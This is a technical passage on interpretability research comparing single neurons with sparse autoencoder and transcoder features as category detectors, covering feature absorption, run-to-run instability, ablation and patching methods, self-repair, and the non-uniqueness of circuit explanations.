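If F1 is high at *k* = 1, a single neuron comes close to separating the category. If F1 drops as *k* shrinks, the category may be spread over polysemantic neurons, or it may be a union of narrower categories that have their own neurons. In the Pythia models, for example, different neurons responded to the names of athletes from different sports, so no one neuron covered all athletes. On a wider range of text, most of these neurons responded to anything about their sport, and the "hockey" neuron seemed to respond to Canada.

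The best single neurons detected the kind of text a word appears in. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for French, for code in the programming language Go, and for documents from the US patent office, mostly in the middle layers. Many programming languages use the word "return", but the Go neuron responded to it only in Go code. But the French neuron also responded to French names in non-French text, and many of the code neurons were inactive on comments in code.

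Two-word phrases gave a very different result. The researchers tested 21 phrases, such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. The contrast set contained each word of the phrase paired with a different word. For each phrase, they found many neurons that separated it almost perfectly from the contrast set. But on ordinary text, the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases, including one neuron that responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

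Gurnee and colleagues found that adding up the activations of three of these polysemantic neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from all the other word pairs they observed. Each neuron also responds to many other phrases, but the three have few of those phrases in common, so their sum is high mainly for "social security". Two-word phrases suit this kind of shared representation because only one can end at a given word, so their features never occur at the same position.

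A unit can also have a high F1 for the wrong category. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers when the contrast set was a sample of other text. In the full text, titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and section headings accounted for the rest.

Larger models did not always have single neurons that separated a category better. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to read from a few neurons as models grew, but this changed little for parts of speech and two-word phrases. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a larger model may split a category that a smaller one represents with a single neuron. For words in capital letters, it might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. These models are tiny by current standards, so the results are weak evidence about which categories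 have a good neuron in a current model.

### How sparse autoencoders and transcoders work

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. Its encoder turns a layer's activations *a* into a longer list of learned features *f*, and its decoder tries to recover the activations from that list:

*f* = ReLU(*Ea* + *b*)

*â* = *Df* + *c*

Here *E* and *D* are matrices of weights, and *b* and *c* are lists of constants. Each column of *D* is the direction that one learned feature adds to the reconstruction *â*. Training needs no labels. It adjusts the weights to reduce

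loss = |*a* − *â*|² + *λ*(*f*₁ + … + *f*ₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which favours using few features at a time and is weighted by *λ*. The columns of *D* usually have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking *f* and enlarging *D*. Some newer designs replace the ReLU with TopK or JumpReLU. TopK keeps the *k* largest features and sets the rest to zero, so it doesn't need the penalty. JumpReLU sets a feature to zero if it is below that feature's own threshold, but its training still includes a sparsity penalty.

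A transcoder has the same parts as an autoencoder, but it learns to predict a layer's output from the layer's input. It is therefore a substitute for the layer's computation, whereas an autoencoder re-describes one set of activations.

A small example shows why researchers expected learned features to separate categories better than neurons do. Suppose a layer has two units but stores three features, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Each unit responds to two of the features. When only the third feature is active, at strength 1, the activations are (0.6, 0.8). An autoencoder with three outputs could describe this as 0.6 of the first feature plus 0.8 of the second, with a penalty of 1.4*λ*, or as 1.0 of the third, with a penalty of *λ*. Both descriptions are exact, but the second has the smaller penalty, so training favours giving the third feature its own output.

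This relies on the features occurring separately often enough. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning theory, notes that if two features always occur together in the data, no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably tell them apart. Features that overlap only partly cause a subtler problem, described below under absorption.

### The test on 113 tasks

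In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They used existing autoencoders for two language models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 learned features whose average activations differed most between the two answers and fitted a linear probe to them. They compared these probes with logistic regression, the standard way to fit a linear probe, and four other methods, all applied directly to the layer's activations.

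The main test simulated choosing a method without seeing the test data. For each task, the researchers picked the method with the highest AUROC on validation data, then scored it on separate test data. When they added the autoencoder probes to the options, they picked one in 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. In a direct comparison, the autoencoder probes beat the other methods on only 2.2% of the datasets.

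Kantamneni and colleagues found no meaningful average improvement from autoencoder probes in any of three settings with poor data, where they had expected learned features to help most. They cut the number of training examples to as few as two, made one answer much rarer than the other, and gave up to half of the training examples the wrong label. The probes also did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts.

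An earlier report from 2024 found a small advantage for learned features, but it used each feature's maximum activation over all the words of a text instead of its activation on the last word. When Kantamneni and colleagues also used the maximum, on 60 datasets, the autoencoder probes' share of wins rose to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they added a competing probe that could also use the whole text.

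Logistic regression fits thousands of weights to one category, such as front pages, while an autoencoder learns its features without reference to that category. These results therefore don't show that learned features separate categories worse than neurons do. The poor results with few training examples are stronger evidence against learned features. If the autoencoder had already isolated each category in a handful of features, a probe that only had to fit weights for 16 of them should have had a clear advantage when examples were scarce.

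Some individual features did very well. One had an AUROC of 0.989 for identifying places in Italy, although its automatically written description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another had an AUROC of 0.82 for distinguishing ChatGPT text from human text, but it responded mainly to full stops, and the ChatGPT texts in that dataset were more likely to end with one.

A feature for ungrammatical text shows a possible advantage of learning features without labels. Its AUROC on a well-known grammar dataset was only 0.76, but many of its apparent errors were on mislabelled sentences. On sentences where a majority of three language models disagreed with the dataset's label, this single feature did better than logistic regression, probably because logistic regression had learned partly from the wrong labels, while the researchers had used those labels only to select the feature.

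### Single neurons against transcoders

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, ran the more direct comparison, with one neuron against one learned feature. In most recent language models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, so it can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski treated each sign as a separate candidate, giving two per neuron. In much of the study they also "sparsified" the layer, keeping only its strongest activations on each word, typically 32 to 128.

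On the 113 tasks, the neurons won:

| Model | AUROC, one neuron | AUROC, one transcoder feature | Tasks won by neuron | Tasks won by transcoder | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.883 | 0.843 | 79 | 15 | 19 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.877 | 0.849 | 70 | 18 | 25 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.876 | 0.829 | 83 | 13 | 17 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.872 | 0.802 | 87 | 8 | 18 |

These scores use the layer that did best on the test data for each task, which makes both columns somewhat too high. A second set of averages in the same study is lower, but the neurons are still ahead in all eight models, by 0.011 to 0.071.

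Using more neurons helped more than switching to learned features. In Gemma 3 4B, going from one neuron to 16 raised the average AUROC from 0.877 to 0.919, while 16 transcoder features reached 0.907.

The tasks where transcoders did better were consistently those about two-word phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore built a larger test with 1,500 phrases that are common on the web and whose words occur together much more often than by chance. As in the 2023 work, the contrast set had each word without its partner. The transcoders did better in every layer tested. With one feature per phrase, their average AUROC in Gemma 3 4B ranged from 0.964 to 0.988 across the first six layers, compared with 0.854 to 0.891 for single neurons. With eight per phrase, the neurons also reached at least 0.98.

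Because a polysemantic neuron can pass this test, the researchers added a check that they call a match. They take the neuron or learned feature that did best on a phrase in the first six layers and find the passage of web text on which it is most active. If that passage contains the phrase, it counts as a match. (An appendix describes the measure as covering the ten strongest passages, but the published percentages use only the strongest.)

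| Model | Candidates | Phrases matched |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Neurons | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Transcoder features | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Neurons | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Transcoder features | 21.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | Neurons in routed experts | 20.1% |

In Qwen 3 4B, single neurons had an average AUROC of about 0.95 on the phrases, but almost none were most active on the phrase they had been chosen for. The "social security" neurons showed the same pattern, separating the phrase well from a narrow contrast set but responding more strongly to something else in ordinary text.

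Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has 128 blocks of 704 neurons, called routed experts, and the model sends each word to only eight of them. This adds up to about 90,000 neurons per layer, compared with 10,240 in Gemma 3 4B. A larger layer has more room for neurons that are specific to rare phrases, and Shabalin and Piotrowski take the 20.1% as preliminary evidence that larger models of this kind could have neurons as specific as transcoder features. The same table gives 0.9% for another group of the model's neurons, presumably those in the shared expert that processes every word.

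A match is weak evidence of separation because it depends on a single passage. A feature could be most active on "public health" and also active on many other phrases. The match rate also depends heavily on how researchers train the transcoder. The 21.7% for Qwen comes from a design called Matryoshka, which requires the first part of the feature list to reconstruct well without the rest. An ordinary transcoder for the same model had a similar AUROC but matched only 2.6% of phrases.

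In the later layers, single neurons and learned features overlap considerably. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons, reading from and writing to nearly the same directions. In the second half of Gemma 3 4B, these copies made up about 7% of one transcoder's features but 53% of the features active on a typical word. In one layer, the typical copy was active about a third as often as the neuron it resembled, so it behaved much like that neuron with a higher threshold.

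A higher threshold may explain part of why learned features look cleaner. The researchers showed a language model ten passages for each of two neurons and asked it which neuron another passage belonged to. The model was about as accurate for neurons as for transcoder features when the passages came from the top of the activation range. Accuracy dropped noticeably more for neurons than for transcoder features when the passages came from the whole range.

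Some learned features can't be replaced by a single neuron with a higher threshold. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in one layer respond, but none is specific to red. Transcoder features that combine two to four neurons do pick out red.

### Feature absorption

A learned feature can seem to represent a simple category and still be inactive on some of its members. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) discovered this in *A is for Absorption* while looking for features that respond to the first letter of a word. In an autoencoder for the language model Gemma-2-2B, feature 6510 responded to words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. But its activation was zero on the word "short", although the model can spell "short" and a linear probe on the same layer detected its first letter. Feature 1085 responded to "short" and variants such as "SHORT"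 instead.

The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Let *s* be the direction for "starts with S" and *h* the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The word "sun" then produces *s*, and "short" produces *s* + *h*. The autoencoder can represent the two words in either of these ways:

| | Separate features | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the S feature | *s* | *s* |
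| Direction of the "short" feature | *h* | (*s* + *h*)/√2 |
| Activations on "sun" (S feature, "short" feature) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Activations on "short" (S feature, "short" feature) | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Sparsity penalty on "short" | 2*λ* | 1.41*λ* |

Both solutions reconstruct the words perfectly, but absorption has the lower penalty. Absorption only requires the encoder to give the S feature a weight of −1 on *h*. On "short", the S feature then outputs ReLU(1 − 1) = 0, because the "short" feature has absorbed the information that the word starts with S.

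Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism with four artificial features. When these occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. They then changed the data so that one feature, present in 5% of inputs, occurred only together with another, present in 25%. The learned feature for the more common one stopped activating whenever the rarer one was present. Its precision was still perfect, but it missed one in five of the inputs that contained the more common feature.

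In the real autoencoder, feature 1085 had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the cosine for feature 6510. On "short", however, its activation was about five times feature 6510's usual activation, so it contributed about as much of the S direction as feature 6510 usually does. Setting feature 1085 to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short". The effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the S direction from the feature.

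Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they examined, including hundreds of public ones. Changing the sparsity didn't solve the problem. First-letter features tended to have high precision and low recall in autoencoders with very few features active at a time, and low precision and high recall in those with many. None of the first-letter features matched the linear probe.

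Absorption is different from feature splitting, in which several learned features divide a category between them in a recognisable way. In another autoencoder, one feature responded to words starting with a lowercase "l" and another to words starting with a capital "L". A sparse probe can detect such a split because its F1 rises sharply when *k* goes from one to two. Absorption is harder to notice because the missing cases are specific words that have their own features, and a random test sample may include few of them.

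Missing a single word like "short" makes the feature fail the strict test. If we allow a few misses, the feature passes, but the misses are systematic, so anyone who relies on it will miss the same words every time. Chanin and colleagues consider this a particular problem for monitoring a model for bias or deception. Transcoders may be less prone to absorption, since Shabalin and Piotrowski report none in theirs by default, although some of their changes to the training produced it.

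### How well learned features fit their descriptions

Apart from absorption, a feature can miss inputs that fit its description because the description is too broad. Kantamneni and colleagues examined a feature described as "mentions of living rooms", which separated English sentences containing the phrase "living room" from others with an AUROC of 0.99. When they translated the sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64, and the feature was inactive on the French phrase itself. The feature responded mainly to the English words.

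Paulo and Belrose (2025) made a broader measurement in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They had a language model describe every feature in two autoencoders with about 32,000 features each, then scored how well each description distinguished 100 texts that activated the feature from 100 that didn't. The average score was 0.72 out of 1, and only a quarter of the descriptions scored above 0.8. If the score is the share of texts classified correctly, guessing would give 0.5, so the typical description is better than guessing but still often misclassifies texts.

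This score combines misses and false alarms, and a low value may reflect a bad description of a consistent feature. Neuron descriptions have had the same problem. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) write in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* that in a 2023 project on GPT-2 XL, only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons had a description that predicted their activations with a correlation of at least 0.8.

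Many learned features may have no simple meaning at the level of words. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) examined which words each feature makes the model more likely to produce. In two Gemma-2 models, these words formed a coherent group, such as "cold", "frozen" and "freezer", for only about a quarter of features. The exact share depends on cut-offs that Liu and Deng chose after inspecting examples. A feature that fails their test could still track something wider than a word, such as a topic, or help direct attention in the next layer.

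Most learned features are poor detectors of categories that researchers choose in advance. Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *GPT and Prejudice*, trained a small language model on 37 novels, mostly from the nineteenth century, and tested its learned features on 665 short prompts about 11 concepts, including marriage, wealth and duty. They scored each feature by average precision, which is 1 if every prompt with the concept ranks above every prompt without it. In every layer, the features' scores on their best-fitting concepts averaged between 0.22 and 0.27, though a few features exceeded 0.55. The small model and small autoencoders probably explain some of the low scores.

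### Different training runs find different features

Training an autoencoder starts from random weights, and Paulo and Belrose tested how much the result depends on them. They trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, with the same text in the same order, and changed only the starting weights. The order of an autoencoder's features is arbitrary, so they used an algorithm that pairs each feature with one in the other autoencoder to maximize the average similarity. They counted a pair as shared if the algorithm chose it when comparing both encoders and decoders, and the two features had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each comparison.

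Only 42% of the features were shared. In a larger autoencoder for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, 30% were shared. With nine autoencoders for the Pythia layer, about 35% of a typical autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight. The criterion for sharing isn't especially strict, since a cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees between two features.

The features that appeared in only one run had lower description scores on average, but some were very clear. One, with a score of 0.865, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its closest partner in the other autoencoder responded to fragments of longer words, often in languages other than English.

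The amount of disagreement depends on the design. Autoencoders trained with the sparsity penalty agreed more than those using TopK. Earlier studies of small autoencoders for GPT-2 found that more than 90% of features were shared. Longer training increased agreement, while adding more features reduced it. Costa and Tolooshams list this instability among the known limits of sparse autoencoders, along with theoretical results showing that different sets of features can fit the same data.

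Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same problem in transcoders. In a TopK transcoder with 32,000 features, about 9,800 recurred in a second run, and 7,600 of those were close copies of neurons. When they increased the transcoder to a million features, only about 22,000 recurred. They conclude that most of the features a transcoder learns reliably are close copies of neurons. Their JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 features is an exception, because about 67,000 features recurred but only 13,000 were copies of neurons. The other recurring features may correspond to something real in the layer that no single neuron captures.

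They also initialized some transcoders with the neurons' directions instead of random ones. The share of features whose encoder direction was at least moderately similar to a neuron's rose from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss faster. So two very different lists of features can describe the same layer about equally well, and we can't use the loss to choose between them.

This makes it hard to call a learned feature the location of a concept. One autoencoder may have a feature for country names in Supreme Court citations while another trained on the same language model has none. The second autoencoder may spread the same information over several features or lose it in the reconstruction error. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of learned features is a useful way of dividing up a layer's activations, not a list of the features the model "truly" uses. A feature that recurs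 in many runs is more likely to be one the model uses, but recurrence doesn't prove it, because a bias in the training objective, such as the one that causes absorption, affects every run.

A neuron doesn't have this problem, since it is part of the trained network and is the same for everyone who examines it. However, the category it separates, if any, may not have a name.

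## Whether the network uses the unit

A separating unit has no effect on the output if its outgoing weights are zero. Unit P is an example in this invented network, where three hidden units feed one output:

output = 0 × P + Q − R

The network labels a photograph a bicycle if the output is at least 2.

| Photograph | Unit P | Unit Q | Unit R | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing bicycle | 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
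| Child's bicycle | 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Motorcycle | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Tree | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

Unit P separates the bicycles from the other photographs, but the output would be the same if P were always 0 or always 1,000. The network depends on both Q and R to label the photographs correctly, although neither unit separates the bicycles. Without Q, the output never rises above zero and the network misses both bicycles. Without R, the motorcycle scores 5 and the network labels it a bicycle.

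A unit's outgoing weights are rarely exactly zero in a trained network, but they can be too small to change any label, or a later layer can cancel the unit's contribution. To find out whether a network uses a unit, researchers change the unit's activation and measure the change in the output.

### Ways to change an activation

The simplest method, zero ablation, sets the activation to 0 on every input. This can do damage unrelated to the category. Unit E in the heron example had activations of 11 to 15 on herons and 10 on everything else. Setting it to 0 removes the information about herons, but it also removes a constant 10 that the next layer may rely on.

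Mean ablation replaces a unit's activation with its average over a reference set. For unit E, that average is 10.75. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that this removes only the information that varies across the reference set. That is usually an advantage, but it can hide a unit's role. If every text in the reference set is French, a neuron for French may have nearly the same activation on every text, so replacing that activation with the mean changes almost nothing.

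Mean ablation can also do more damage than zero ablation. Unit R's mean is 2.25. If R is fixed there, the racing bicycle scores 1.75 and the motorcycle 2.75, so the network gets both wrong, whereas setting R to 0 causes only one mistake. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found the same pattern in image networks trained on CIFAR-10. This is probably because ReLU channels are often at zero anyway, whereas fixing them at their mean sends the next layer a weak signal on every image. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) sensibly repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation.

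Activation patching copies a unit's activation from one input's run into another's. If we run the network on the motorcycle but give R its value from the racing bicycle, the output rises from 1 to 5. Doing the same with P doesn't change the output. Patching Q lowers the output from 1 to 0, because Q is lower on this bicycle than on the motorcycle. Q's weight is positive, but someone who tested only this pair might conclude that Q counts against bicycles.

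The direction of patching matters too. Suppose either of two units is enough to trigger the "bicycle" output. Copying one unit's activation from a tree run into a bicycle run then doesn't remove that output, because the other unit still triggers it. Copying the unit's activation from the bicycle run into the tree run does trigger the output. If the output needs both units, only the first test reveals each unit's role. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) confirms that the choice of patching method and output measure can change the conclusions.

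Clamping fixes an activation at a chosen value, and steering usually multiplies it or adds to it. Bau and colleagues did this with 20 "door" units in a network that generates pictures of churches. Turning the units on added doors to buildings but not to the sky. Such experiments show what a unit can do, which may differ from what it normally does. If P's outgoing weight were 0.001, clamping P at 5,000 would make the network label every photograph a bicycle, although P normally adds at most 0.005 to the output.

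### When other units take over

Ablation can also miss a unit that the network uses. Suppose the output is P + B, where B is a later unit that computes max(0, *e* − P) and *e* is another signal that equals 5 on bicycles. When P is 5, B is 0 and P supplies the whole output. If we set P to 0, B rises to 5 and the output stays the same. Removing B alone doesn't change the output either. We see that the output depends on these units only when we remove both and it falls to 0.

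Something similar happens in language models. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another partly made up for the loss by increasing its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that models also compensate on ordinary text when individual attention heads are disabled, and describes this compensation as imperfect and noisy.

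Some of this compensation happens without a backup unit, because language models repeatedly rescale their running total to a standard size. Suppose the standard size is 1, and two contributions at right angles have sizes 3 and 4. Their total has size 5, so rescaling reduces them to 0.6 and 0.8. If we remove the first, the total has size 4, and rescaling reduces the second only to 1. The second contribution then has more influence on the output, although the component that produced it hasn't changed.

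*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) proposes another explanation, that what looks like repair is partly a weakening of effects that already lowered the answer's score. This explanation is based partly on a task in which a language model has to complete a sentence with the right name. Some attention heads lower that name's score even in the intact model. When researchers remove the heads that raise the score, the opposing heads lower it by a smaller amount, so the score falls less than expected.

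### The dispute over selective units

Morcos and colleagues started the best-known debate about whether networks use their selective units. In three networks, trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they set units to zero one at a time and measured how much the loss on test images rose. They compared this increase with each unit's class selectivity, the CCMAS score described earlier.

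Morcos and colleagues found that selective units were no more important than others. The rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, where more selective units tended to matter less. Early layers produced most of the negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. Networks that had memorised random labels depended more on individual units than networks that had learned real labels. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might harm performance, and that studying them might be misleading.

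However, the loss in these experiments was an average over all classes. If removing a unit lowers accuracy on one of 365 classes by 23 percentage points and doesn't affect the others, overall accuracy falls by only 0.06 points.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured how removing a unit affected accuracy on each class. They used two kinds of network, AlexNet and ResNet18, trained on ImageNet's objects or on 365 kinds of scene. In the scene-trained AlexNet, removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. More than half the units in the last convolutional layer, when removed individually, lowered accuracy on at least one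 class by over 10 points.

The largest drop among 365 classes will be inflated by chance, since each class had only 200 test images. Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions in the same layer, which generally did less damage to the worst-affected class than removing a unit. This helps rule out chance as the main explanation.

The two sets of measurements hardly conflict. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing a selective unit has little effect on overall accuracy, and in their network, removing more selective units again reduced it less. But removing those units also caused larger drops in accuracy on whichever class was most affected. This is strong evidence against the suggestion that selective units are unimportant, at least for image classifiers.

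A unit's selectivity for a class is only weak evidence that the network uses the unit for that class. Zhou and colleagues tried to predict which class would be hurt most by removing each unit, and were right for 38% to 39% of units. That is far better than guessing among 365 classes, but still wrong for most units. One unit that responds to beds helps explain this, because the network uses it to recognize youth hostels.

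Bau and colleagues went further in 2020 by removing groups of units from the last convolutional layer of their VGG-16 scene classifier. They ranked its 512 units by how much each one's removal hurt the recognition of ski resorts in the training images, and tested the effect on other images:

| Units removed | Ski resort accuracy | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
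| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The ski resort figures are balanced accuracies, for which guessing gives 50%. If a photograph counts as a ski resort only when that is the network's top label, false alarms are rare, and the drop from 81.4% to 53.5% means the network went from recognizing about 63% of ski resorts to about 7%. Across all 365 scenes, removing the 20 most important units for a scene reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points.

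The network relies on a small part of the layer for each scene. The four most important units for ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees rather than ski resorts themselves, and removing just those four lowered the accuracy to 64.0%. But the researchers chose these units because removing them did damage, so the result doesn't show that units chosen for separating a category are important.

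### Training networks without selective units

Ablation only shows whether a finished network depends on its selective units. It can't show whether the network needed to develop them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by adding selectivity to the training loss:

loss = cross-entropy − *α* × average selectivity

A negative *α* discourages selective units and a positive one encourages them. In a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, an *α* of −1 reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, selectivity could fall by a factor of about 20 while accuracy dropped only about 2 points. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, to as low as about 25% for the ResNet18.

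The penalty didn't simply move selectivity from single units to directions that combine units. Leavitt and Morcos found that the maximum selectivity of any direction in each layer also fell, though it barely changed in the last two convolutional layers.

These results are compatible with the per-class damage that Zhou and colleagues and Bau and colleagues found, because a network can depend on its bed unit even if different training would have produced an equally accurate network without one. The penalty acts on CCMAS, which can be low even for a separating unit such as unit E, so a network with low average selectivity could still have separating units.

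Selective units may matter more at some stages of training than others. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet rose sharply during the first pass through the data. It then fell within a few passes in the earlier layers but stayed high in the last ones.

### Small groups of neurons in language models

In 2026, two studies looked for the neurons behind particular behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with about 459,000 neurons of the kind they examined. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* began with subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". The researchers estimated each neuron's effect on the gap between the two verbs' scores, kept the neurons with the largest effects, and set the others to their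 means. They measured the result as

faithfulness = (gap with the circuit − gap with no neurons) / (gap with the full model − gap with no neurons)

where "no neurons" means that every neuron is at its mean. If the gap is 4 in the full model, 1 with no neurons and 3.7 with the circuit, faithfulness is 2.7/3, or 0.9. A second test, completeness, sets the circuit's neurons to their means and keeps the rest. The same formula should then give a value near 0.

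About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both tests. These counts treat the same neuron at two positions in the sentence as two neurons. They include only neurons, not attention heads.

The researchers then studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which require an intermediate step (here, Texas). They traced 257 influential neurons, picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into six groups. Suppressing the two "Texas" neurons made the model name the capital of another state. Across 50 such questions, changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

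This is good evidence that the model uses these neurons for the intermediate step, but it doesn't show that they separate the categories they are labeled with. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, according to its description. The researchers also chose the 23 neurons by hand and selected a steering strength for each group, so the full circuit is probably less orderly than the match between labels and effects suggests.

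Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched without choosing the behaviours first. For each of about ten million texts, they found the five neurons in each layer with the largest estimated effect on the next word. They linked neurons that appeared together unusually often and divided the resulting network of links into groups. They then tested each group on new texts, using zero ablation in some or all of the group's layers:

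1. Removing the group must substantially change the model's prediction.
2. Keeping the group and removing the other neurons in those layers must largely preserve the prediction. (A few neurons that are important on a large share of texts also stay.)
3. Removing the group and the other neurons together must substantially change the prediction. Otherwise the second test would be too easy, because the layers wouldn't matter.

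One group of six neurons in six layers makes the model favour words that start with a vowel after "an". KL divergence measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change, with 0 meaning no change. On texts ending in "an", removing the six neurons produced a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping them, along with four of the generally important neurons, and removing the other 86,006 in those layers produced only 0.053. The group's role was also specific to "an", since 99.7% of the texts on which the full group passed the tests ended in that word.

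Groups of at most 128 neurons passed all three tests in at least one layer for 10.3% of new texts. Shuffled groups did so for 3%, apparently in a smaller version of the experiment. The 10.3% figure falls to 3.3% if one group has to account for at least twelve layers. Shilov and colleagues point out that the search may have missed other small groups.

### Several explanations can pass the same tests

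More than one group of units might pass tests like these. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call this the identifiability problem. They studied networks small enough that they could check nearly every possible explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first looked for circuits that still computed XOR after the removal of everything else, and found 85. They then tried to describe each circuit's units as logic gates and found an average of about 536 consistent descriptions per circuit. A unit can have more than one description because its meaning depends on the threshold. Suppose a unit computes *a* + *b*:

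| *a* | *b* | Unit | Threshold of 1 | Threshold of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | off | off |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | on | off |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | on | off |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | on | on |

The unit detects "*a* or *b*" with a threshold of 1 and "*a* and *b*" with a threshold of 2, and XOR can be built from either version.

Méloux and colleagues also wrote down two algorithms for XOR, then swapped activations between inputs to find places in the network that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one description.

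These counts overstate the disagreement about location. Any circuit that produces the right output counts as valid, so adding a harmless unit to a working circuit creates a second one. But Méloux and colleagues found that even preferring the smallest circuit doesn't leave a single explanation. They acknowledge that toy networks may differ from large language models in this respect, but they still found 3,209 valid circuits in the final layers alone of a somewhat larger network that distinguished the digits 0 and 1.

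Shilov and colleagues tested every subset of the six "an" neurons in a real language model, with all the other neurons in their layers removed except the generally important ones. Removing any one of the six left the divergence at 0.06 to 0.07, about the same as with all six. One neuron in layer 14 reduced the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68 by itself. But two of the others could replace it, reducing the divergence to about 0.2. Someone who found only the layer 14 neuron, or only the other two, might say that the behaviour was located there.

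This undermines the inference that because a unit is enough, the concept is located only in that unit. It doesn't undermine the claim that the unit separates a category, which depends only on the unit's activations, or a measured effect of removing the unit.

Further tests can narrow the candidates. If the behaviour survives after a proposed circuit is removed from the full network, as in the completeness test, there is a copy elsewhere. Removing units in pairs or larger groups can reveal backups, although there are too many groups to try them all. Patching in both directions finds units that patching in one direction would miss, and testing random groups of the same size shows how much damage to expect by chance. A candidate is also more convincing if it can be used to correctly predict the effect of a new intervention, such as setting the unit halfway between its values for a bicycle and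 a tree.

How much of this evidence is necessary depends on the purpose. Someone who only wants to change a model's answer can use any unit that reliably does so, which Méloux and colleagues accept as reasonable. Claiming that a function is located in a particular unit requires evidence that other units can't perform it. In another of Shilov and colleagues' groups, which copies names from earlier in a text, removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, so the rest of the group couldn't replace it. But that test also removed the group's neighbours in the same layers, and one of them might be able to replace the neuron in the intact model.
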